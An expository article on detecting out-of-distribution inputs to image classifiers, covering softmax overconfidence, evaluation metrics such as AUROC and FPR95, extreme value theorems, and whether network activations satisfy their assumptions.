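# Extreme value theory applied to neural network activations for detecting anomalous inputs

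## Anomalous inputs, activations and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs to a trained machine learning model that come from a different source than its training data. A detector should flag these inputs, which are called out-of-distribution, or anomalous, while inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, or normal. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network turns each image into many internal numbers, called activations, and several detectors use the largest and smallest of these. Some researchers also use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima and the tails of distributions, to decide how large a value must be to count as anomalous. But a detector can use a maximum without the theory, so evidence that extreme activations are a useful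 signal does not show that the theory adds anything.

### Why the classifier's own probability is a poor alarm

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022), in *XOOD*, give the example of a network trained only on images of horses and giraffes, which will label a picture of an elephant as one or the other.

The probability that comes with a network's answer is a limited safeguard against anomalous inputs, because it only compares the trained classes with each other. The network first computes one raw score per class, called the logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. These probabilities add up to 100% over the trained classes whatever the picture shows,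 so "horse" can get a high probability by scoring well above "giraffe" and the other classes, even if the picture shows none of them.

The exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into lopsided probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives over 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. High probability on an input far from the training data is called overconfidence, and in some networks it can get arbitrarily close to 100% if the input is far enough away.

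### Activations, feature maps and logits

To see what else the network has to offer, suppose the elephant goes through the horse-and-giraffe network, and look at one layer near the end. The layer has two filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across the grid of numbers from the previous layer, computing a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid is a feature map, and each filter's grid is one channel. Here are the two maps, with invented numbers:

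```
Channel A              Channel B
 0.4   1.2  -0.3       -0.2   0.9  -2.4
 2.1   3.7   0.8        1.5  -0.7   0.3
-0.6   0.5  -1.1        0.0   2.6  -1.8
```

The largest number in the layer is 3.7, at the center of channel A, and the smallest is −2.4, at the top right of channel B. These are the layer's global maximum and minimum for this image, taken over all positions and channels. Real layers often have hundreds of channels and larger grids, but their global maximum and minimum are found the same way.

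The network then applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear step, to every number separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After ReLU the global maximum is still 3.7, but the global minimum is 0, as it would be for any image that produced at least one negative value in this layer. Anyone using the minimum therefore has to take it before ReLU, as Berglind and colleagues do.

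Many image networks then average each map. With the negatives set to zero, channel A averages 0.97 and channel B 0.59. These two averages form the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, or logits, which are weighted sums of the averages. If "horse" has weights 3 and −1 and "giraffe" has weights −1 and 2, the logits are about 2.31 and 0.21, and softmax gives the elephant image an 89% probability of being a horse.

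Each of these steps discards something. Averaging hides the 3.7, since a map with 0.97 in every cell would have given the same result. Computing the logits can also lose information. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 penultimate activations and 1,000 logits. Because there are more activations than logits, some changes to the activations leave every logit unchanged. Softmax then drops the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to both of the elephant's logits would still give 89%.

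*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows how much discarding the level of the logits can matter. It compares a normal image with a photograph of a house number, using a network whose classes were animals and vehicles. The top probabilities were 1.0 for the normal image and 0.99 for the house number. The energy, a score that keeps the level of the logits, was −11.19 for the normal image and −7.11 for the house number. This is one hand-picked pair, but it shows why researchers look for the signal further back in the network.

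### Near and far anomalies, and the usual datasets

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of anomalous data in earlier work and proposed one. A source of inputs is out-of-distribution if some region of possible inputs holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training source's. Pictures of cars meet this definition for a classifier of animals. They count a blurry photograph of a dog as normal, because its correct label, "dog", is still one of the classifier's classes. In practice, researchers conventionally train on one public dataset and take the anomalies from another, and they reuse the same few datasets.

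- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images in the same format, but 100 classes.
- **SVHN** consists of small color photographs of house numbers.
- **LSUN** is a collection of scenes. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made a cropped and a resized version of its test images to match CIFAR's format.
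- **Textures** has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as striped or honeycombed.
- **ImageNet**, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Anomalies are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a shared set of tests and code for comparing detectors, defines near anomalies as those that differ from the training data only in what they depict, and far anomalies as those that also differ in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) as near anomalies. Their far anomalies are handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures and a set of scenes.

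ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to separate "near" from "far" test sets by meaning, so the sets were sorted by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" there means little more than "easy", so citing those results as proof that distant inputs are easier to detect would be circular.

Two of the datasets have known faults. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized LSUN images because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial, so a near-perfect result on them is weak evidence. Textures is a flawed test for detectors used with ImageNet classifiers. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that about a quarter of those from Textures contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes. Many "striped" images, for instance, show a zebra, and a detector that correctly accepts them as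 normal is marked wrong.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector reduces each input to a single score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Suppose higher scores mean "more anomalous", and 20 normal inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of 20 anomalous inputs, sixteen score 30, two score 14.5, one scores 9.5 and one scores 3.5.

AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs to compare. The sixteen inputs at 30 beat all 20 normal ones, which makes 320 wins. The two at 14.5 beat 14 each, the one at 9.5 beats 9 and the one at 3.5 beats 3. The total is 360 wins out of 400, an AUROC of 90%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the two kinds of error against each other; the area equals this chance.)

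AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so a misleading probability can still be a usable score. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the average top probability on noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 90% because real digits mostly received even higher probabilities.

FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 normal inputs puts the threshold between 19 and 20. Four of the 20 anomalous inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 20%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and accepted anomalies count as false positives because the convention treats normal inputs as the positives. The measure is practical because an engineer can set the threshold from normal data alone, before any anomaly has turned up.

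FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network, using Textures as the anomalies. Energy had a better FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

Some researchers instead report the true negative rate at 95%, the share of anomalous inputs that the detector catches at the same threshold. It equals 100% minus FPR95, so it would be 80% in the example, and higher is better. Berglind and colleagues use it in their tables, where they list 40.2 for softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the anomalies. That corresponds to an FPR95 of 59.8%.

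*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) reverses the definition of FPR95, which is easy to miss because the name is the same. Its detector, SPADE, fits extreme value distributions to distances inside the network. The paper sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the *anomalous* inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs it wrongly rejects. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 anomalies means flagging every score of 9.5 or higher, which includes the 11 normal inputs with scores from 10 to 20. FPR95 is then 55% instead of 20%, although the detector and its scores are the same.

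Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found both definitions in use, in studies that cite each other without mentioning the difference. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the usual definition, which treats normal inputs as the positives. AUROC is the same under either definition, so it is the safer number to compare across studies.

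### The scores that serve as comparisons

Five existing scores serve as the usual yardsticks for detectors built on extreme activations.

- **Softmax confidence** is the highest class probability, and a low value marks an input as anomalous.
- **Energy** is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all logits, so it is high when all the logits are low.
- **Mahalanobis distance**, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for this purpose, is the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class average, measured relative to how much the training activations vary in each direction.
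- **Nearest-neighbor distance** is the distance from an input's activations to those of the k-th closest training example, for some fixed k.
- **Gram matrices** record how strongly pairs of channels are active together, and the score adds up how far these values fall outside the range seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues ran all five under the same conditions, with a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. These are their AUROC figures in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group:

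| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Gram matrices | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |

Every score does worse on near anomalies than on far ones. Nearest-neighbor distance performs best on CIFAR-10, but for near anomalies on ImageNet, none of the other four scores in the table beats softmax confidence, which is the oldest and simplest.

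The Gram matrix row deserves some suspicion. Berglind and colleagues, quoting the score's inventors, list an AUROC of 99.1% on a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 71.7% on their far group, which also includes SVHN. The network, the code and the other datasets in the group all differ, and it is hard to tell which of these accounts for the gap. The gap is far wider than the improvements usually claimed for new detectors, so a comparison between two detectors is most meaningful when one team has run both on the same network.

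## What extreme value theory proves about maxima and tails

Building a detector on a layer's largest activation requires knowing how large that activation usually gets on normal inputs. Extreme value theory addresses a simpler version of this problem, with a batch of random numbers in place of the layer. It has two central theorems, one about the largest number in a batch and one about all the numbers above a high threshold. Neither requires knowing the exact distribution of the numbers, which makes them attractive for neural networks, whose activation distributions are unknown.

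### The largest of 1,024 exponential values

Take a batch of 1,024 independent draws from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that a single draw exceeds x is e^(−x). The maximum stays at or below 10 only if all 1,024 draws do, and because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply:

```
P(maximum ≤ 10) = (1 − e^(−10))^1024 ≈ 0.955
```

The maximum exceeds 10 in about 4.5% of batches, although a single draw exceeds 10 only about once in 22,000. The maximum is below 5 in only about one batch in 1,000.

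The most likely value of the maximum is ln 1,024, or 6.93. A single draw exceeds this level with probability 1/1,024, so a batch has on average one value above it. The median is a little higher, at 7.30, because the distribution of the maximum has a longer upper tail than lower tail. Doubling the batch to 2,048 draws shifts the distribution up by ln 2, about 0.69, and hardly changes its spread.

For draws from any other distribution, let F(x) be the chance that one draw is at most x. The chance that the maximum of n draws is at most x is then F(x)^n. In practice F is estimated, and raising it to a large power magnifies the errors. The maximum of 1,024 draws exceeds x about 10% of the time if F(x) is 0.9999, but over 18% of the time if F(x) is 0.9998. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish those two values by counting. Extreme value theory avoids the problem by describing the shape that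 F^n takes when n is large.

### The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem

As the sample size n grows, the maximum approaches the highest value the distribution allows, or increases without bound if there is none. For the maximum's distribution to settle into a stable shape, one has to subtract a suitable number bₙ from the maximum and divide the result by another, aₙ. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, bₙ is ln n and aₙ is 1.

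Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett stated the main result in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave the first rigorous proof in 1943. Suppose the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. If their rescaled maxima converge to any distribution at all, other than a single fixed number, then the limit is a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

```
H(x) = exp( −(1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ) )     if ξ is not 0
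H(x) = exp( −exp(−(x − μ)/ψ) )             if ξ = 0
```

H(x) is the chance that the maximum is at most x. The parameter μ sets the location, ψ the scale, and the tail index ξ the shape. The first formula applies wherever the expression in the inner bracket is positive.

So few limits are possible because of a consistency requirement, which Smith and Weissman present as the basis of the theorem in their draft textbook *Extreme Values*. If a very large batch is split into k equal blocks, its maximum is the largest of the k block maxima. If the blocks are large too, the batch maximum and the block maxima all have nearly the limiting shape. So the largest of k draws from the limit must have the same shape as one draw, apart from a shift and a stretch, and only GEV distributions have this property. With ξ = 0 the shift is ln k times the scale, which explains the 0.69 in the exponential example.

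The sign of ξ determines the type of tail. If ξ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution and the tail is heavy, with the chance of exceeding x falling only as x^(−1/ξ). If ξ is zero, as for the exponential distribution, the limit is a Gumbel distribution and the chance falls roughly exponentially. If ξ is negative, the limit is a Weibull-type distribution, which has an upper bound at μ − ψ/ξ.

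Smith and Weissman give an example with a negative index. The meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson fitted a GEV by hand to 92 years of annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, and got ξ = −0.258. The highest flood on record was 30 feet, and the fit put the absolute maximum at 33.2 feet.

The sign convention is worth checking when comparing sources. Jenkinson, like many older authors, used a parameter equal to −ξ. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (Sagar, Subhash and colleagues, 2024), a survey for communications engineers, at one point links a positive index to a bounded tail, which is the reverse of what its own formulas imply.

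### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

Taking the maximum keeps one number from each batch and discards the second largest, which may be nearly as informative. The other theorem uses every value above a high threshold u. These values are called exceedances, and the theorem describes their excesses, the amounts by which they exceed u.

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, introduced the idea by considering the remaining life of a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, the distribution of remaining life does not depend on t, so a bulb that has burned for 1,000 hours is expected to last as long as a new one. For other distributions it does depend on t, but de Haan showed that if the remaining life, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as t grows, that limit must be exponential or a power law. His result covered distributions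 without an upper bound.

De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, developed this into the general theorem. For a high threshold, the excess y approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

```
G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)     if ξ is not 0
G(y) = 1 − exp(−y/σ)             if ξ = 0
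```

The scale σ depends on the threshold. The tail index ξ is the same as in the GEV for the maximum, and Pickands proved that the limit for exceedances exists exactly when the limit for the maximum does. For σ = 1, the table gives the chance that an exceedance lies more than a given distance above the threshold.

| Tail index | More than 1 above | More than 3 above | More than 5 above | More than 10 above |
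|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 16% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| 0 | 37% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| −0.25 | 32% | 0.39% | 0 | 0 |

The three rows are fairly similar close to the threshold, where most of the data lie, but differ greatly ten units above it. An estimate of ξ therefore matters most where there are the fewest observations to check it against.

The number of exceedances connects the two theorems, because it is approximately Poisson-distributed when the threshold is high. In the exponential example with a threshold of 5, a batch has on average 1,024 × e^(−5), or 6.9, exceedances. Each has a 0.67% chance of lying more than 5 units above the threshold, so the expected number of values above 10 is 0.0465. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.0465), which is again 4.5%.

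A low threshold includes values from the body of the distribution, where the GPD is a poor approximation, while a high one leaves too few values for a reliable estimate. The theorem guarantees that the approximation improves as the threshold rises, but it does not specify how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good enough.

### The condition both theorems need

Both theorems assume that the limit exists. When it does, the distribution of the individual draws belongs to the domain of attraction of the corresponding GEV. Gnedenko worked out what this requires for each type of tail.

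For a heavy tail, multiplying a high threshold by a fixed factor must divide the chance of exceeding it by another fixed factor. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling a high threshold makes exceeding it about eight times less likely, so the tail index ξ is 1/3. For a negative index, the same rule applies to the distance from the upper limit. With a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, halving the distance to 1 halves the chance, so ξ = −1. The Gumbel case, ξ = 0, requires the rescaled excess over a threshold to approach an exponential distribution as the threshold rises. The exponential, Gaussian and lognormal distributions satisfy this, but so do some distributions with an upper limit, so ξ = 0 does not prove that a quantity is unbounded.

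According to Pickands, the condition holds for all common continuous distributions, but one can construct exceptions. Smith and Weissman use one whose chance of exceeding x is 1/ln x. Squaring x only halves that chance, so the tail is heavier than any power law, and no rescaling gives the maximum a limit. Discrete distributions such as the Poisson and the geometric are a more practical problem. The maximum of n geometric counts moves in whole steps, and because its spread does not grow with n, the steps never become small enough for a smooth curve to fit.

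### Minima

The smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, so the theory of maxima also covers minima. Minima were part of the subject from the start. Sagar and colleagues recount that Tippett, who worked for the British cotton industry, found that the weakest fibers in a thread determined its strength.

The two ends of a distribution can have different tail indices. The minimum of 1,024 exponential values has a mean of only 1/1,024, because the values cannot go below zero. Reversing the signs makes zero an upper limit, so the index for the minimum is −1, while the index for the maximum is 0. A method that uses both the largest and smallest activations therefore has to fit each tail separately.

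### Dependence between draws

In their basic form, both theorems assume independent draws. In *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, Leadbetter studied sequences in which values at distant positions are nearly independent but high values may come in clusters. Under general conditions, the clustering changes the effective number of draws but not the type of the limiting distribution.

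The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this change. The maximum of n dependent draws is at most x with probability approximately F(x)^(θn) instead of F(x)^n, so it behaves like the maximum of θn independent draws. Usually θ is 1 divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) uses the same interpretation for heavy-tailed sequences.

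Suppose the 1,024 exponential values consist of 256 independent values, each repeated four times in a row. Every cluster then has four members, and θ is 1/4. The most likely maximum falls from 6.93 to ln 256, which is 5.55, and the chance of passing 10 falls from 4.5% to about 1.2%. An estimate of that chance that ignored the repetition would be nearly four times too high. The tail index is still 0.

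Correlation alone does not produce clusters of extremes. If the correlation between values n steps apart in a Gaussian sequence shrinks faster than 1/ln n, the extremal index is 1 and the maximum has the same limiting distribution as for independent draws, even if neighboring values are clearly correlated.

A component shared by all the draws is more damaging. If a whole batch is multiplied by one random factor that differs from batch to batch, the distribution of the maximum depends on that factor, and adding more values to the batch does not average it out. Smith and Weissman mention sequences with such a persistent component as a case where even the condition on distant values fails. They regard that condition as mild for most natural processes, but consider the absence of clustering "much more questionable". Whether activations meet either condition is an empirical question, which the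 next section covers.

### Draws from different distributions

Sagar and colleagues point out that if the draws are independent but come from different distributions, the limit need not be a GEV, and there is no general recipe for the rescaling. For example, suppose 1,023 draws never exceed 1 and the remaining draw always falls between 1 and 2. The maximum is then always that one draw, whose distribution can have any shape.

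Less artificial mixtures also cause trouble. If 16 (1.6%) of the 1,024 exponential values in the earlier example have mean 3 instead of 1, the chance that the maximum exceeds 10 rises from 4.5% to about 47%. Nearly all of the increase comes from those 16 values. A calculation that treated all the values as draws from the majority's distribution would underestimate the chance by a factor of ten. The total number of values is a poor guide to the maximum when a few of them vary on a much larger scale.

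### Slow convergence for Gaussian data

The theorems describe limits, so their formulas are only approximations for a finite batch. For 1,024 exponential values, the Gumbel formula gives the chance that the maximum exceeds 10 correctly to three digits. It is much less accurate for Gaussian values. Smith and Weissman show that the error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n, where n is the number of values. Going from 1,024 values to about a million doubles ln n, which roughly halves the error.

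The maximum of 1,024 draws from a standard Gaussian has a 3.2% chance of exceeding 4, but the Gumbel approximation gives 6.2%. A GEV with a slightly negative index, here about −0.10, gives 2.1%, which is closer but too low. Fisher and Tippett already knew of this improvement, which statisticians call the penultimate approximation. For n draws, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/(ln n)².

The better approximation has a negative index, which implies an upper limit, in this example about 5.9 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so this one is an artifact of fitting a finite batch. Smith and Weissman conclude that statisticians should fit the full GEV instead of fixing ξ at 0, but should not take a fitted upper limit as proof that a real one exists. The same caution applies to Jenkinson's 33.2 feet and would apply to a fitted ceiling on activations.

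### Rare values and values from another source

The results so far concern draws from one distribution, or at least from a known arrangement of distributions. They can be used to extrapolate the tail of the sampled distribution, but they do not imply that an input from another distribution will land in that tail.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), a review of the field, explicitly assumes for prediction problems that test points far from the training data come from the same distribution as the training data. Such points are rare but bound to appear eventually. Out-of-distribution inputs do not fit this assumption because they come from a different distribution.

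An extreme value can belong to the ordinary tail of the data or have a separate cause. Smith and Weissman discuss 15 years of insurance claims by an oil company, in which the largest of 393 claims accounted for 26% of the total cost. They describe such a pattern as fairly typical of insurance data, even though the largest claim looks like an outlier. They also discuss the Chinese runner Wang Junxia, who in 1993 beat the 3,000-meter world record by more than 16 seconds. Statistical analyses supported the suspicion that the results of that season were highly unusual, but no athlete failed a drug test, and direct evidence of illegal drug use became public only many years later. Statisticians could use earlier race times to estimate how improbable the performances were, but not to determine their cause.

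In their section on anomaly detection, Engelke and colleagues explain that researchers label a point an anomaly if it lies in a region to which the training distribution assigns very low probability, and use extreme value theory to estimate that probability. This is a sensible test of whether the point is unusual for normal data. Using it to test where the point came from also requires assuming that inputs from other sources tend to fall in those regions.

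The exponential example shows how much depends on this premise. A detector that flags every batch whose maximum exceeds 10 gives false alarms on 4.5% of normal batches. It catches about 73% of batches from an anomalous source that produces exponential values with mean 1.5, but only about two in a million from a source with mean 0.5. A second alarm for maxima below 5 would catch about 95% of the batches from the mean-0.5 source, but would also flag one more normal batch in 1,000. Batches from a source whose maxima have the same distribution as the normal ones would be flagged no more often than normal batches. Extreme value theory gives the false-alarm rates, but the detection rates depend entirely on the distributions of the other sources.

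An alarm also does not give the probability that an input is anomalous. If one batch in 100 comes from the source with mean 1.5, only about 14% of the batches above 10 are anomalous, because normal batches are much more common. Computing that figure requires knowing how common anomalies are and how often they are detected, and neither can be derived from the tail of the normal data.

Extreme value theory can sometimes distinguish anomalies from training data, but only with an additional assumption about the anomalies. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Edoardo Vignotto and Engelke that assumes anomalies come from a distribution that does not overlap with the training distribution. The method uses the distances from a new point to the training points. If the new point lies where training data occur, the number of training points within a small distance δ grows like δ^p, where p is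 the number of dimensions, so the lower tail of the distances has index −1/p. If the new point is an anomaly, there is a gap around it, and its nearest training points all lie at almost the same distance. A standard estimate of the tail index then converges to 0, which allows a statistical test.

Other methods in the review try to separate normal from abnormal extremes. They describe each observation by its size and its direction, meaning which of its components are large together. An observation can then be suspicious because its large components are rarely large together in the training data. A single global maximum lacks this information because it records only the size of the largest component. These methods still leave out anomalies that are not extreme, and Engelke and colleagues note that this work assumes some other method will handle them.

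## How far activations meet the theory's assumptions

Applying the theorem about maxima to a neural network means treating each activation in one layer, for one image, as a draw. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions gives a block of 65,536 draws, and the global maximum is the largest of them. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and that this distribution has a suitable tail. Activations are clearly neither independent nor identically distributed. Whether they have a suitable tail is harder to judge, because much of the theory concerns random networks and most measurements on trained networks describe the bulk of the values.

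### Dependence within a layer

A 3-by-3 filter computes each value from nine positions in every input channel, and it reuses six of them when it moves one step sideways. The overlap grows with depth. After five such layers, each value depends on an 11-by-11 patch of the image, and two side-by-side values share 110 of their 121 pixels.

In *Understanding the Distributions of Aggregation Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, Ong, Husain and Bober (2021) plotted pairs of values from the last convolutional layer of trained image classifiers, using CIFAR images. They found that the values can be strongly correlated, both within a channel and between channels. They had to account for these correlations even to predict the variance of a channel's average.

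Correlation is only indirect evidence about maxima, which depend on whether the very highest values occur together. Engelke and colleagues describe a coefficient for this, defined as the chance that one value passes a high quantile, given that another has passed the same quantile of its own distribution, as the quantile approaches 100%. For two Gaussian values, the coefficient is zero unless they are perfectly correlated, but they may still pass the thresholds a real layer reaches together quite often. Scatter plots of ordinary values do not settle whether the coefficient is zero for activations.

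If high activations do cluster, assuming independence puts the alarm threshold too high. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) describes this bias for physical loads. It corrects the bias by first computing the maximum as if the draws were independent, then adjusting it with the extremal index. Without the correction, a detector raises fewer false alarms than the engineer intended but misses more anomalies.

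The activations in a layer can also share a common factor, and including more positions does not average it out. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, including the maximum. Real networks have bias terms, so this scaling is only approximate, but differences in contrast between images can still raise or lower all the activations in a block together.

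### Channels and classes with different distributions

Ong and colleagues fit a separate distribution to each channel, with its own shape and scale. The draws in a layer therefore do not share one distribution, and the global maximum can depend mostly on a few channels with large scales. These differences also complicate the correction for clustering. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes earlier work on the difficulty of defining an extremal index when the draws have different distributions. The correction makes more sense for one channel at a time, because the positions within a channel are more alike.

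Differences between classes add a second mixture, this time across images. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the layer maximum follows a Gumbel distribution with the same scale in each. Nine classes share the same location, and the tenth's is 2 scale units higher. A threshold that flags 5% of all normal images will flag about 3.2% of images from the nine classes and about 21% from the tenth. The overall rate is correct, but the tenth class causes over 40% of the false alarms.

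A histogram might not show this. Berglind and colleagues observed a single peak in the layer maxima of normal images, but the mixture in this example also has only one peak.

### Zeros after ReLU

The zeros that ReLU produces form a spike in the activation distribution. *Intra-layer Nonuniform Quantization for Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2016) shows that in VGG-16, an older image network, most activations after ReLU are zero in each convolutional layer it plots. Ong and colleagues model each channel after ReLU with a probability of being exactly zero and a gamma distribution, which has an exponential-type tail, for the positive values.

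With so many zeros, the minimum after ReLU is zero for practically every image, normal or anomalous, which makes it useless as a score.

Smoother activation functions can have the same problem. GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies each value by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below it. Its output never falls below about −0.17, so in a large layer the minimum after GELU is nearly always close to that value. As with ReLU, taking the minimum before the activation function avoids the problem.

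The zeros matter less for maxima, but they reduce the effective number of draws, since a zero cannot be the largest value if any value is positive. If 20% of the 65,536 activations are positive, the maximum is the largest of about 13,100 values. If another image makes only 10% of them positive, and the positive values follow the same distribution with an exponential tail, its maximum will typically be ln 2, or 0.69, scale units lower. A layer's maximum therefore depends on how many units respond as well as how strongly.

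### A finite upper limit

Pixel values lie in a closed, bounded range, and a continuous function on such a range has a maximum. Standard networks are continuous functions of their input, so each activation has a finite upper limit. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, use this argument to conclude that the error of a network approximating a continuous function cannot have a positive tail index, but they note that standard estimators often give positive values. For the same reason, the tail index of an activation cannot be positive.

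Junike and Oesting propose an estimator that always gives a negative index, and they tested it on a network that prices financial options. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts and fitted the tail to the 270 largest errors in each. The fitted probabilities matched the true ones for errors that occur in 0.01% to 0.25% of cases. The estimates were unreliable for rarer errors because they depended on an uncertain estimate of the upper limit on the error.

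Activations on text inputs are also bounded, for a simpler reason. The language model GPT-2 Small accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The number of possible inputs is enormous but finite, so one of them must produce the largest activation.

The upper limit on an activation may still be far above anything a detector encounters. With pixels between 0 and 1, a first-layer filter reaches its highest output when every pixel under a positive weight is 1 and every pixel under a negative weight is 0. Few photographs are likely to contain exactly that pattern. In large language models the observed maxima are very large, and *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that in most model families they increase with the number of parameters. So although the limit rules out a truly heavy tail, it does not determine the tail's shape over the range that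 real inputs cover.

A network also cannot easily create a heavy tail from inputs that lack one. *Modelling and simulating spatial extremes by combining extreme value theory* (2021) relies on this for image-like generator networks, whose output is bounded or light-tailed if their random input is. The method therefore fits a GEV distribution to each output variable separately. But heavier tails can arise if the weights are random too.

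### Deeper units in random networks

In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018) fixed one input, drew all of a network's weights from a Gaussian distribution, and studied how a unit's activation varies across draws. In the first layer, a unit is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed inputs, so it is Gaussian. In the second layer, new Gaussian weights multiply values that are already random, and these products have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Each further layer adds another random factor.

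"Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level" proves that, with Gaussian priors on the weights, the chance of a unit in layer ℓ exceeding a large x falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/ℓ)) or faster. This bound is Gaussian in layer 1, exponential in layer 2, and declines more slowly in each later layer. The result covers ReLU and other functions that grow linearly in at least one direction, but not sigmoid and similar functions, which keep the units bounded. Pooling does not change the exponent, so in a convolutional network ℓ counts the convolutional and fully connected layers.

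An upper bound alone does not show how heavy a tail is. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, gave a lower bound of the same form for ReLU networks of any finite width. They also simulated a network with four hidden layers of four units, using a million sets of weights, and the tails agreed visually with the predicted exponents.

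All of these tails still have a tail index of 0, because they decline faster than any power law. In a finite sample they can look quite different. *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) shows that for tails of the form exp(−x^(1/θ)), the maximum of n draws behaves as if the index were about (θ − 1)/ln n. Here θ is ℓ/2, which gives these values:

| Layer | Tail falls like | Apparent index, 1,024 draws | Apparent index, about a million draws |
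|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(−x²) | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| 4 | exp(−x^0.5) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10 | exp(−x^0.2) | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The middle column is rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation. But it suggests that a GEV fitted to units from layer 10 could easily indicate a heavy tail when the true index is 0, and that even a million draws would not correct the error.

These results describe how activations vary across different sets of weights, whereas a detector uses one trained network and varies the input. Even in a random network, the heavier tails do not carry over to a block of activations from one layer. Each unit of a fully connected layer is a sum of the activations in the layer below, weighted by its own independent Gaussian weights. Given those activations, the units are therefore independent Gaussian draws with a common variance proportional to the sum of the squared activations.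 The heavy tail arises because this sum of squares differs from one set of weights to another. For a single input and a single network, it is fixed and only sets the scale of the whole block.

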